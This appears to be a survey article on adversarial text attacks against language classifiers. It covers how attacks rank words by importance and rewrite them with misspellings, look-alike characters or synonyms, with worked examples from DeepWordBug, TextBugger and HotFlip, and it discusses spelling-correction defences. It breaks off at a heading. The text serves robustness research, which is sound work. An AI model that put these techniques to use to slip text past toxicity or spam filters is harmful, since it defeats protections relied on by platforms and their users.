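# Word importance ranking and word transformation: how adversarial text attacks choose words and rewrite them

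## The success condition and the basic terms

An adversarial text attack changes a few words of a text so that a machine-learning model gives a different output, but a human reader still takes the text to mean the same thing. Researchers build these attacks to test how robust language-processing models are, and some then train models on the altered texts to make the models harder to fool. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library for running attacks, gives an example. A sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence. An attack called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", and the classifier rated the new sentence negative with 100 percent confidence.

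The model under attack is the victim model, F. It takes a text X and returns a label F(X), in this case "positive". It also assigns a probability F_Y(X) to each possible label Y. In the example, the probability of "positive" was 0.99 before the swap and close to 0 after it. The victim was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers adapt to tasks such as sorting reviews. Larger models can also be victims. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked Llama 3 as a classifier of film reviews. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), the researchers turned each exam question into a classification task with four labels by converting a language model's raw scores for the answers A, B, C and D into probabilities.

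Many attacks have a selection step, S, that finds the words the victim model relies on most, and a transformation, T, that rewrites them. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) calls these steps word selection and word replacement, Belde and colleagues call them selection and modification, and *DiffuseDef* (2024) calls them word importance ranking and word substitution. A word importance ranking orders the words of a text by how strongly each one affects the victim model's output. Attacks usually compute it by deleting or masking each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the current label falls. A ranking-based attack computes the ranking first and then rewrites words in that order, while a ranking-free attack fixes no order in advance and searches over positions and replacements together or at random.

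### What the attacker can see

How an attack finds the important words depends on how much of F the attacker can access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, calls word selection trivial in this setting. One backward pass through the network gives every word a score. The score is only an approximation because it treats the model as nearly linear around the input and holds all the other words fixed, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*.

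With soft-label access, the attacker can't see the model's weights but can send it texts and read the probabilities it returns. Each call to the model is a query. Most papers call this "black-box" access, but Ghosh and Rusert note that some earlier work called it "grey-box" because the probabilities partly reveal what the model is doing.

With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the model's final label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *LBA* that this is the practical case, since most real-world services return no confidence scores. They add that queries cost money and that a long run of nearly identical texts can expose the attacker. Without probabilities, it is much harder to rank words. Suppose that deleting "perfect" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70. An attacker with soft labels would see the drop of 0.29 and move the word up the list, but one with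 hard labels would see "positive" both times and could not tell that "perfect" matters more than "by". Transfer attacks, such as the one in *SEP-Attack* (2026), prepare the rewritten text without querying the victim model.

### The success condition

A compact way to write down what a two-step attack has to achieve is

F(T(S(X))) ≠ F(X).

The left side reads from the inside out. S takes the original text, marks the words to change and puts them in order. T rewrites the marked words. F labels the result, and the attack succeeds if this label differs from the one F gave the original text. In the example, S marks "perfect", T replaces it with "spotless", and F returns "negative".

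This formula is shorthand. The condition that Jin and colleagues state has two parts. A valid adversarial example X_adv must satisfy

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score that the attacker will accept. S and T do not appear in this condition; they are the two steps of the algorithm that produces X_adv. Writing T(S(X)) for X_adv gives the shorthand, at the price of dropping the similarity requirement.

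Without that requirement, an attacker could replace a positive review with any negative one and count the new label as a success. Attacks on image classifiers can meet it by changing pixels too slightly for the eye to see. Readers can always tell two different texts apart, so text attacks need a definition of "close enough". The TextAttack library's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* groups attacks by two such definitions. Some use visual similarity, changing a few characters so that the result looks like the original with typing errors. Others use similarity of meaning and treat the rewritten text as a paraphrase.

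An automatic similarity score can also let through a text that a reader would reject. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed the review's label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because a person might well do the same.

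The shorthand also omits the true label. Suppose F wrongly labels a positive review negative, and a rewrite then changes the label to positive. This satisfies the formula, but the attacker has only corrected the model's mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore require the original prediction to match the correct label Y, and TextAttack skips every text the model misclassifies. Once F(X) = Y holds, the conditions F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and F(X_adv) ≠ Y are equivalent, which is why papers use them interchangeably.

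Y must also remain the correct label for the rewritten text, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume in *Searching for a Search Method*. A rewrite that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but there are exceptions. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label, in which case a model that switches labels is correct.

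A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. With only two labels, the distinction disappears. An attack on a translation model may have no label to change. Roth and colleagues describe one that changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence, which made the German translation read "22°C". *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) gives a definition that covers these cases. The rewritten text must satisfy a goal function, which tests whether the output has changed as the attacker wants, and a set of constraints, which test whether the rewrite is valid. Papers on hard-label attacks often add a limit on queries. In Guo and colleagues' version, the attacker looks for the best rewrite, judged by fluency and similarity, among those that change the label within the query limit.

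Finally, the shorthand has S and T act once, whereas real attacks alternate between rewriting the text and querying F. A typical ranking-based attack takes the highest-ranked word, tries each candidate replacement and sends the resulting texts to F. If one of them changes the label, the attack ends. If none does, the attack keeps the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word. It fails if it runs out of words. TextFooler ranks the words once at the start, while the attack of Ghosh and Rusert selects a new position after each replacement that fails to change the label, excluding those it has already changed. In both attacks, F is used inside S and T as well as outside them, because the attacker queries it to order the words and again to choose between synonyms.

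### Why attacks select words first

An attacker with unlimited queries would not need S. It would be enough to try every combination of replacements and keep the best text that changes the label. The trouble is the number of combinations. Let a text have n words, and let each word have K candidate replacements. Every position then has K + 1 options, the original word or one of its replacements, and the choices multiply across positions. Taking away the one combination that leaves the text unchanged gives

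(K + 1)^n − 1

possible rewrites. Yoo and colleagues state the same count in their own symbols. For the five-word review above and K = 10 it is 161,050, which a patient attacker could work through. For a text of 20 words it is about 6.7 × 10^20, and a million queries a second would take some 21 million years. Constraints rule out many of these texts, so the count is an upper limit on the search space, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

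Ranking the words first reduces the number of queries to a manageable level. The attacker deletes each of the 20 words in turn, which takes 20 queries, and then goes down the ranked list trying 10 replacements for each word, which takes at most 200 more. The total is at most 220, plus one query for the original text. A greedy search without a ranking needs more queries than this but fewer than an exhaustive search. It tries every replacement at every position, keeps the single best change and starts again on the remaining words, which takes at most 200 + 190 + … + 10 = 2,100 queries. In general, the number of queries grows in proportion to n × K for the ranked search and n² × K for the greedy search without a ranking.

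Yoo and colleagues use the letters in these formulas differently. In their paper, S(x) is the whole search space of a text, T(x) is the transformation, T alone is the number of substitutes for each word, and W is the number of words. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses S for a small group of words that keeps a prediction from changing.

Attacks tend to make far fewer queries than the limit allows. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for each word, which would allow 1,020 queries for a 20-word text. On film reviews of that average length, Jin and colleagues counted between 123 and 166 queries, depending on the victim model, because the attack discards many synonyms before it queries the model and stops as soon as the label changes. Longer texts still take many more queries, with the same attack needing between 3,343 and 4,403 on news articles that averaged 885 words. Ghosh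 and Rusert stress that an attack of this type makes n queries before it changes any word.

Jin and colleagues also use the selection step to help preserve the text's meaning. If only some keywords drive a prediction, an attack that changes those first can stop sooner, and a text with fewer changes is more likely to keep its meaning.

Ranking saves work, but it usually scores each word on its own. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", an example from Liang and colleagues, the praise comes from "hard" and "resist" together, and a score for either word alone can miss it. Guo and colleagues also object to the search that follows the ranking, because once an attack has made its choice at one position and moved on, it never tries combinations that need a different choice there.

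### How researchers measure an attack

TextAttack's documentation gives results for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, run on 200 film reviews against a small recurrent neural network. Before any attack, the network classified 157 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 78.5 percent, and misclassified the other 43. The attack was tried only on the 157, and it changed the network's label for 128 and failed on 29.

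The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack changes a correct prediction, here 128 of 157, or 81.5 percent. After-attack accuracy is the victim model's accuracy on the test texts after the attack, here 29 of 200 reviews, or 14.5 percent. Belde and colleagues compute the success rate as the original accuracy minus the after-attack accuracy, divided by the original accuracy, which also gives 81.5 percent. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of successes by the size of the whole test set, which would give 64 percent on these data. Success rates from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same denominator.

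The perturbation rate is the percentage of words in a text that the attack changed. In the DeepWordBug run it averaged 15.5 percent, or about three words in a review of 19, and the attack used 32.7 queries on average. According to the documentation, these averages cover "157 successful attacks", but only 128 attacks succeeded, so it is unclear which texts were included. Including failed attacks can change the average number of queries, because a failed attack often uses more queries than a successful one, working through more of the text before it stops. Belde and colleagues average queries, similarity and perturbation over successful attacks only, while Ghosh and Rusert report average queries both with and without failed attacks.

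To measure similarity, most researchers use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and take the cosine of the angle between the two texts' lists. A cosine closer to 1 means the texts are more alike. Jin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, while Belde and colleagues use a newer model, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in each case. Yoo and colleagues also check fluency by measuring the change in perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text.

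A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's access to the model and query budget. TextFooler used soft labels and an average of 827 queries per text to cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 97.0 to 6.6 percent, a success rate of about 93 percent. Liang and colleagues ran eight hard-label attacks on BERT with Yelp reviews, allowing 100 queries per text, and the best success rate was 9.7 percent.

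## 2016 to 2018: the first attacks that ranked words

One of the first attacks on a neural text classifier rewrote words without ranking them. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward from each word to the next. This one had a fixed dictionary of 10,000 words and turned each word into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers.

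The attacker had white-box access. The attack picked a word and computed the gradient for its embedding, which gave the direction that would lower the probability of the current label. It then searched the dictionary for the word closest to that direction, replaced the original with it, and repeated this with other words until the label changed. The attack used gradients only to choose replacements. The published algorithm gives no rule for picking which word to replace, and Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe the choice as random in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*.

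The attack changed the predicted label of all 2,000 reviews in the training set by replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. But the method had no way to preserve grammar or meaning, and it turned a review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one".

### Importance by erasure

A way to choose the position came from research on explaining what networks do. In February 2016, *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* introduced an omission score, which measures how far a network's internal representation of a sentence moves when one word is removed. When "pizza" was removed from a picture caption, for example, the caption's main theme became salad and a bowl, and the network retrieved an image of a dining table.

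A few months later, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) tested scores of this kind by deleting words in order of relevance and measuring the classifier's accuracy, which fell faster than when words were deleted at random. Gradients gave a useful order, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers to the input words, gave a better one.

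Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure to sentiment classifiers. Let Y be the correct label and let L(X) = −log F_Y(X), which is close to 0 when the model is confident and right. The importance of a word w in a text X is then the relative change

[L(X without w) − L(X)] / L(X),

averaged over the test texts that contain w. (The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would give important words negative scores, but its tables give them positive ones.) If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.70, L rises from 0.010 to 0.357 and the word scores about 34. In the most accurate of the three networks they tested, "masterpiece" came top with 104. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. One was "revelatory" in a negative review that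 called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance".

In the same paper, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Trying every set would take too long, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the words, with a larger reward for removing fewer. The label change already meets the success condition F(T(S(X))) ≠ F(X), with deletion as the transformation. They noted the connection to adversarial examples in a footnote but distinguished the two, because adversarial examples usually look almost the same as the originals and expose a model's flaws, while erasure is meant to explain its decisions. An attacker would have to replace deletion with an edit that left the message intact.

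### From explanations to targets

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, used erasure to decide the order of attack. Their score for a word w has two cases:

C(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), if the label stays Y;

C(w) = F_Y(X) + F_Z(X without w), if the label changes to Z.

The first expression never exceeds F_Y(X) and the second always does, so words whose deletion alone changes the label rank first. TextFooler later used a similar two-case score.

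To save time on long texts, Samanta and Mehta approximated the score with the gradient of the network's cost function, which measures the error that training is meant to reduce. In a network with embeddings, the gradient for each word is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, and an attacker can rank words by the norm, or overall size, of that vector.

The attack went down the list until the label changed. It could delete an adverb, insert one before an adjective, or replace a word. The replacements included synonyms, words whose sentiment depends on a film's genre (such as "hilarious", which praises a comedy but not a horror film), and typos that are real words, such as "god" for "good". Samanta and Mehta avoided other misspellings because any spell checker would catch them.

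On IMDB film reviews, the attack changed the network's predicted label for 90.64 percent of the test texts, but accuracy fell only from 74.53 to 32.55 percent. This is probably because the algorithm also attacked texts that the network had misclassified, which corrected some of the network's mistakes. Some successful attacks also changed the meaning of the text, as when "a real winner" became "a real whiner".

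In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) used white-box access to find the 50 characters with the largest gradients in each text. They marked every word that contained at least three of these characters and joined neighbouring marked words into "hot" phrases. They chose what to insert from phrases that were common in the target class's training texts, and used the hot phrases in the text under attack to decide where to make changes.

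A later revision of the paper, which cites work from 2018, also describes a version of the attack that doesn't use gradients. It replaces each word in turn with the same number of spaces and records the change in the output. In a description of a television series that the network labelled "Film" with 95.5 percent confidence, blanking out "television" lowered the confidence by 42.2 points, and blanking out "British" lowered it by 26.9. The attacker then inserts, misspells or removes words. In one text, changing "film" to "flim" changed the label from "Film" to "Company" with 99.0 percent confidence. People still did part of the work by hand, and each text took about 15 minutes.

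### DeepWordBug

In January 2018, Gao and colleagues automated both word ranking and word transformation for an attacker with soft labels, a month after HotFlip used gradients to choose positions and replacements together. Their attack, DeepWordBug, can rank words by any of four scores. In the definitions of these scores, x_1, …, x_n are the words of the text, Y is its original label, and u is the "unknown" entry that a model uses for any word missing from its dictionary.

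The replace-1 score measures the effect of making one word unknown:

R1S(x_i) = F_Y(x_1, …, x_i, …, x_n) − F_Y(x_1, …, u, …, x_n).

The temporal head score measures how much a word adds to the text before it:

THS(x_i) = F_Y(x_1, …, x_i) − F_Y(x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The temporal tail score measures how much it adds to the text after it:

TTS(x_i) = F_Y(x_i, …, x_n) − F_Y(x_{i+1}, …, x_n).

The combined score adds the two temporal scores, with a weight λ that the attacker sets:

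CS(x_i) = THS(x_i) + λ × TTS(x_i).

For example, a classifier might rate the review "The acting was never dull" positive with probability 0.90. The table uses invented probabilities of "positive", assigns 0.50 to an empty text, and sets λ to 1.

| Word | Word made unknown | Text up to the word | Text from the word on | R1S | THS | TTS | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
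| acting | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| was | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| never | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| dull | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.15 |

The head score ranks "never" last, because "The acting was never" sounds like the start of a complaint. The tail score ranks "dull" last, because "dull" on its own is negative. The replace-1 and combined scores both rank "never" first and "dull" second.

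DeepWordBug then edits the chosen words by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Artist" becomes "Artsit"), substituting a random letter ("Arxist"), deleting a letter ("Artst") or inserting one ("Articst"). The attack limits the total edit distance, which is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A swap counts as 2 and the other edits count as 1. The published algorithm keeps editing until it reaches this limit, without checking whether the label has already changed.

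Such small edits work because a word-level model with a fixed dictionary looks up each word as a whole. If it finds no match, it uses the embedding for "unknown", so it treats "nevr" the same as "xqzt", while a reader still recognizes "never" in "nevr". In the example, deleting one letter would lower the probability of "positive" to 0.15, the same value as in the table, because the replace-1 score also replaces the word with "unknown".

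Gao and colleagues argue that misspelling a word will rarely produce another real word, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. The risk is higher than this comparison suggests for short words, because a one-letter change often turns them into other real words, such as "good" into "god".

They tested the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions and email, with a maximum edit distance of 30. The victims were a word-level recurrent network and a character-level convolutional network, for which the attack ranked characters instead of words. The table gives the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

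| How the attack chose its targets | Word-level network | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| By size of gradient | 16.5 | 22.1 |
| Temporal head | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Replace-1 | 63.0 | 48.6 |
| Combined | 64.4 | 30.4 |
| Temporal tail | 68.1 | 31.8 |

On Amazon reviews with two labels, for instance, the attack using the combined score cut the word-level network's accuracy from 95.5 to 36.2 percent. Which of the four edits it used made little difference for this network, except that swaps used up the allowance twice as fast.

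For one set of news articles, the paper reports that the gradient method lowered the word-level network's accuracy from 90.5 to 48.5 percent, but it lists this as a fall of 10 percent when it is 46. If the accuracies are right, the gradient method's average fall is about 21 percent, still far below those of the four proposed scores. The limit of 30 edits is also generous, since these articles averaged 41 words and the attack could misspell almost three-quarters of the text. Choosing words at random left accuracy at 89.3 percent, while choosing them by the tail score cut it to 21.3. This gap is hard to explain, because 30 random choices out of 41 words should also hit most of the important ones.

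The "unknown" entry can also favour one label. In the email dataset, 70 percent of unknown words occurred in spam, so misspellings made a message more likely to be labelled "spam". The attack therefore worked better at getting ordinary mail blocked than at getting spam through.

The results on the character-level network show that an attack can succeed without unknown words. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) reduced such networks' accuracy to that of random guessing by changing only five characters.

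Later software runs somewhat different attacks under the same name. The version in OpenAttack, a library of text attacks, changes at most five words. By default, it uses the replace-1 score and replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Its code appears to sort the temporal scores in the wrong direction, which would make the attack start with the least important words.

### TextBugger

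In December 2018, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, combined misspellings with word replacement and tested the result on commercial services. With white-box access, TextBugger computes the Jacobian, a matrix of the gradients of every label's probability with respect to every word, and ranks the words by the entries for the current label:

C(x_i) = ∂F_Y(X) / ∂x_i.

When it has access only to soft labels (the victim model's class probabilities), it ranks sentences before it ranks words. It sends each sentence to the model separately, discards those that get a different label from the whole text, and sorts the rest by F_Y(sentence). Starting with the top sentence, it scores each word by how much F_Y falls when that word is deleted. For a review of 200 words in ten equal sentences, this takes 10 queries to rank the sentences and 20 to score the words in the top sentence. Scoring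 every word in the review would take 200. If the attack succeeds within the top sentence, it doesn't need to score words in the others. But it works through all the words in one sentence, including weak ones, before it reaches a strong word in the next.

For each word, TextBugger tries five edits, which Li and colleagues call bugs:

- insert a space into the word ("f oolish");
- delete a letter other than the first or last ("folish");
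- swap two neighbouring letters inside the word ("fooilsh");
- substitute a character that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish");
- substitute one of the five nearest words in GloVe, a published set of word embeddings ("silly").

The attack keeps the edit that lowers F_Y the most. It stops when the label changes, and it gives up if the similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, falls to 0.8 or below. Li and colleagues found that another set of embeddings placed "worst" close to "better", and they say that using GloVe guarantees a similar meaning. But GloVe also learns from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites often appear in the same contexts.

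The white-box version succeeded 86.7 to 95.2 percent of the time against three models that the researchers trained on IMDB reviews. Changing a random 10 percent of the words succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. The next table gives success rates against online services. Google Perspective judged toxicity in Wikipedia comments, and the others judged sentiment in IMDB reviews.

| Service | DeepWordBug (%) | TextBugger (%) | Words TextBugger changed (%) |
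|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
| IBM Watson | 34.5 | 97.1 | 8.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3 | 100.0 | 5.7 |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1 | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| Google Perspective | 33.5 | 60.1 | 5.6 |

In one review, TextBugger put look-alike characters into "unfortunately" and "terrible" and split "weak" into "wea k". Amazon's service then rated the review 89 percent positive instead of 100 percent negative. TextBugger was also faster, taking 4.61 seconds per review on Amazon's service against 43.98 for DeepWordBug. These comparisons are weak evidence about the two rankings, because DeepWordBug picked its edits at random and changed a fixed 10 percent of words, while TextBugger kept the best of five edits for each word. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised to fix them, so the success rates apply to the services as they were in 2018.

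In a study, 297 online workers gave 94.9 percent of the altered texts their original label, compared with 95.5 percent of unaltered texts. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30.1 percent of the bugs. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and replaced words the hardest.

### Spelling checkers as a defence

If a misspelling works by making a word unknown to the model, correcting the spelling first may protect against it. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting a simple autocorrector in front of a recurrent network that classified news. DeepWordBug had cut the network's accuracy from 88 percent to between 12 and 15 percent. The autocorrector restored it to 82 percent when the attack inserted letters, 77 when it swapped them, 75 when it substituted them and 62 when it deleted them. Deleting two letters from each chosen word defeated the corrector, and accuracy stayed at 34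 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four labels.

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger against a commercial spelling checker that takes context into account. The attack's success rate on IMDB reviews fell from 100 percent to 20.8 percent against Amazon and 32.2 percent against Microsoft. The checker corrected fewer than 10 percent of the words replaced with synonyms, because the synonyms were spelled correctly. Li and colleagues suggested that attackers could replace more words and misspell fewer, as TextFooler does.

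Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a network to recognise misspelled words and placed it in front of the classifier. A single well-chosen character edit lowered BERT's accuracy on a sentiment task from 90.3 to 45.8 percent. The defence restored it to 75 percent, outperforming off-the-shelf spelling checkers.

Misspellings can impair BERT and later language models, even though these models seldom encounter an unknown word. They build rare words from smaller pieces, so a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, as *TokSuite* (2025) observed. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", a single piece that becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types a third "s". Accuracy fell only slightly in its tests, by 1.78 percent for one Qwen-3 model and 0.98 percent for a larger one. However, *Evaluating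 Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and found noticeable losses among both small and large ones. In the older comparisons that *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviewed, GPT-4 performed best and came close to human readers.

Researchers still use both attacks as tests, partly for convenience. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) used TextBugger as one of its three attacks, explaining that TextAttack offers few methods published after 2021. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) ran DeepWordBug against language models that review scientific papers. People comparing the long articles often overlooked the misspellings, but found 96 percent of them once they knew of the attack and read closely.

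## 2017 to 2026: attacks that search without ranking words first

A ranking-based attack such as DeepWordBug uses the original text to fix the order of positions and visits each at most once, so it only has to choose a replacement at each position. A ranking-free attack chooses both where to change the text and what to put there at each step. In the shorthand F(T(S(X))), S disappears or merges with T.

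Ranked and ranking-free attacks can start with different substitutions. In "The acting was never dull", ranking by deletion puts "never" first. Suppose its only acceptable substitute, "rarely", lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.80, while changing "dull" to "tedious" lowers it to 0.60. A ranked attack starts with "rarely", and a ranking-free attack starts with "tedious". They differ because deleting a word measures how much the model relies on it, not how much its synonyms can lower the probability.

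### HotFlip

With white-box access, one gradient can score every pair of position and replacement. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied this mainly to a classifier that reads text character by character. The input represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character c at position i changes two entries of the list, because the entry for a falls from 1 to 0 and the entry for c rises from 0 to 1. Let J be the model's loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The first-order estimate of the change in J is then

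∂J/∂x_i(c) − ∂J/∂x_i(a),

where x_i(c) is the entry for c at position i. HotFlip chooses the i and c that make this difference largest. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips, and a single forward and backward pass gives the estimate for all of them. *OutFlip* (2021) writes the same formula for words, with the added conditions that the two words be similar and share a part of speech.

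HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips that shift the rest of the word to the right, and a deletion as a series that shifts it to the left. It divides the estimate for a series of N flips by √(2N), so that long series don't score higher just because they add up more terms.

HotFlip uses beam search to combine several changes. At each step, it computes a new gradient for each partly altered text it has kept, extends these texts with further flips, and keeps the b sequences of flips with the highest total score. A sequence's score is the sum of the gradient estimates for its flips, each computed on the text after the earlier flips. A search for up to r changes needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every flip exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

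Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorted news into four topics. They set b to 10, let the attack change up to 10 percent of the characters, and ruled out flips that produced another real word. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95 percent. The attack succeeded on more than 90 percent of the texts, even when success required the classifier to have 90 percent confidence in the wrong label.

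They also trained the classifier on altered texts. To save time, they skipped the beam search during training and applied the r best flips from one backward pass all at once. Training on altered texts reduced the success rate of the full attack from 98.2 to 69.3 percent.

HotFlip was less successful with words than with characters. It could only replace a word with a similar one of the same part of speech, and it could not change common function words. Under these limits, replacing one or two words changed the model's classification of only 41 film-review sentences, 2 percent of those it had classified correctly. One successful attack replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review.

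Roth and colleagues list HotFlip under both importance ranking and beam search, since the gradient ranks possible changes. But HotFlip ranks pairs of position and replacement, and recomputes the ranking after every change. Roth and colleagues also describe a hybrid that uses the gradient to shortlist the most promising changes across the whole text, then measures the exact effect of each.

### Greedy search over every position

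Without gradients, an attacker can compare positions by querying the model. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) does this with a greedy search. In each round, the attack tries replacing each word in turn with each of its 15 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which are GloVe vectors adjusted with lists of known synonyms so that opposites are no longer close together. It discards a candidate text if the average of its word vectors has moved too far from the original or if its probability under a language model has changed too much. The next round starts from the remaining candidate with the highest probability of the wrong label. The search stops when that probability reaches 0.7 or when half the words have changed.

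On Yelp reviews, the attack cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 95.3 to 24.0 percent. When the researchers replaced the best change in each round with a random valid one, accuracy stayed at 94.5 percent, so the synonyms alone did almost no harm. Naive Bayes, the only linear model in the test, ended with the lowest accuracy on all three datasets, falling from 87.9 to 9.0 percent on Yelp. These results conflict with the abstract, which describes linear classifiers as less vulnerable than neural networks.

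People correctly labeled 87 percent of the altered Yelp reviews, compared with 93 percent of the originals. Some replacements used the wrong sense of a word, as when "shooting" became "filming" in a headline about an attack.

TextAttack includes a version of this attack that also searches without a ranking, but it stops and counts the attack as successful once the probability of the original label falls below 0.7. A two-label classifier may still return the original label at that point, so success rates from the library's version are not comparable with those in the paper.

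Greedy search keeps one text after each round. The beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested keeps the b best texts and tries every remaining change to each, so it is the same as greedy search when b = 1. It evaluates changes by querying the model, whereas HotFlip uses gradients.

### How far greedy search can fall short

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows when greedy search must come reasonably close to the best attack. Let A be a set of positions in the text, and let f(A) be the highest probability of the target label that an attacker can reach by changing only the words at those positions. The attacker wants the A that maximizes f(A) using at most m positions. Lei and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for classifiers in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

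Adding a position to A never lowers f, because the attacker can always leave that word unchanged. The theorem needs one more assumption, that gains diminish as more words change. If A is part of a larger set B, and i is a position outside B, then

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B).

Functions with this property are called submodular. Under this assumption, a greedy search that always adds the position with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value of f.

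The bound dates from 1978. In any round, adding all m positions of the best set would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because gains diminish, the gains from adding each of these positions on its own sum to at least the whole gap, so one of them must close at least 1/m of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. After m rounds, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is less than 1/e.

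If the best attack on five words would raise the wrong label's probability to 0.95, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 0.60. If the best attack would reach only 0.70, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.44. With two labels, it could then fail even though a successful attack exists.

Lei and colleagues prove that gains diminish for two simple kinds of network:

- a convolutional network without its final softmax layer, whose windows of words don't overlap and whose output weights are all non-negative, if the attacker considers only replacements that raise the output of every filter;
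- a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and is concave (its slope never increases).

Practical models are far from meeting these conditions. The usual activation functions, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, are not concave over their whole range. The guarantee is also for a search that computes f exactly, which can mean choosing all the replacements again each time it adds a position. The attack of Kuleshov and colleagues instead keeps its earlier replacements and adds to them.

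In some texts, the gains may also grow as more words are replaced. In "a brilliant film with a superb cast", replacing either word of praise might raise the probability of "negative" from 0.02 to only 0.05, because the other still signals approval, while replacing both might raise it to 0.60. The second replacement would then add far more than the first. Yoo and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on their experiments, that attacks on transformers (the type of network that includes BERT) may be approximately submodular.

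Lei and colleagues' own attack does rank words, but it updates the ranking in every round. It finds the five words with the largest gradients, tries combinations of their replacements and keeps the best one. On Yelp reviews, it succeeded in 55.9 percent of cases, against 45.0 percent for plain greedy search, and took about a quarter of the time. This may be partly because the victim model's output contained random noise, which can hide the effect of changing a single word.

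### Genetic algorithms

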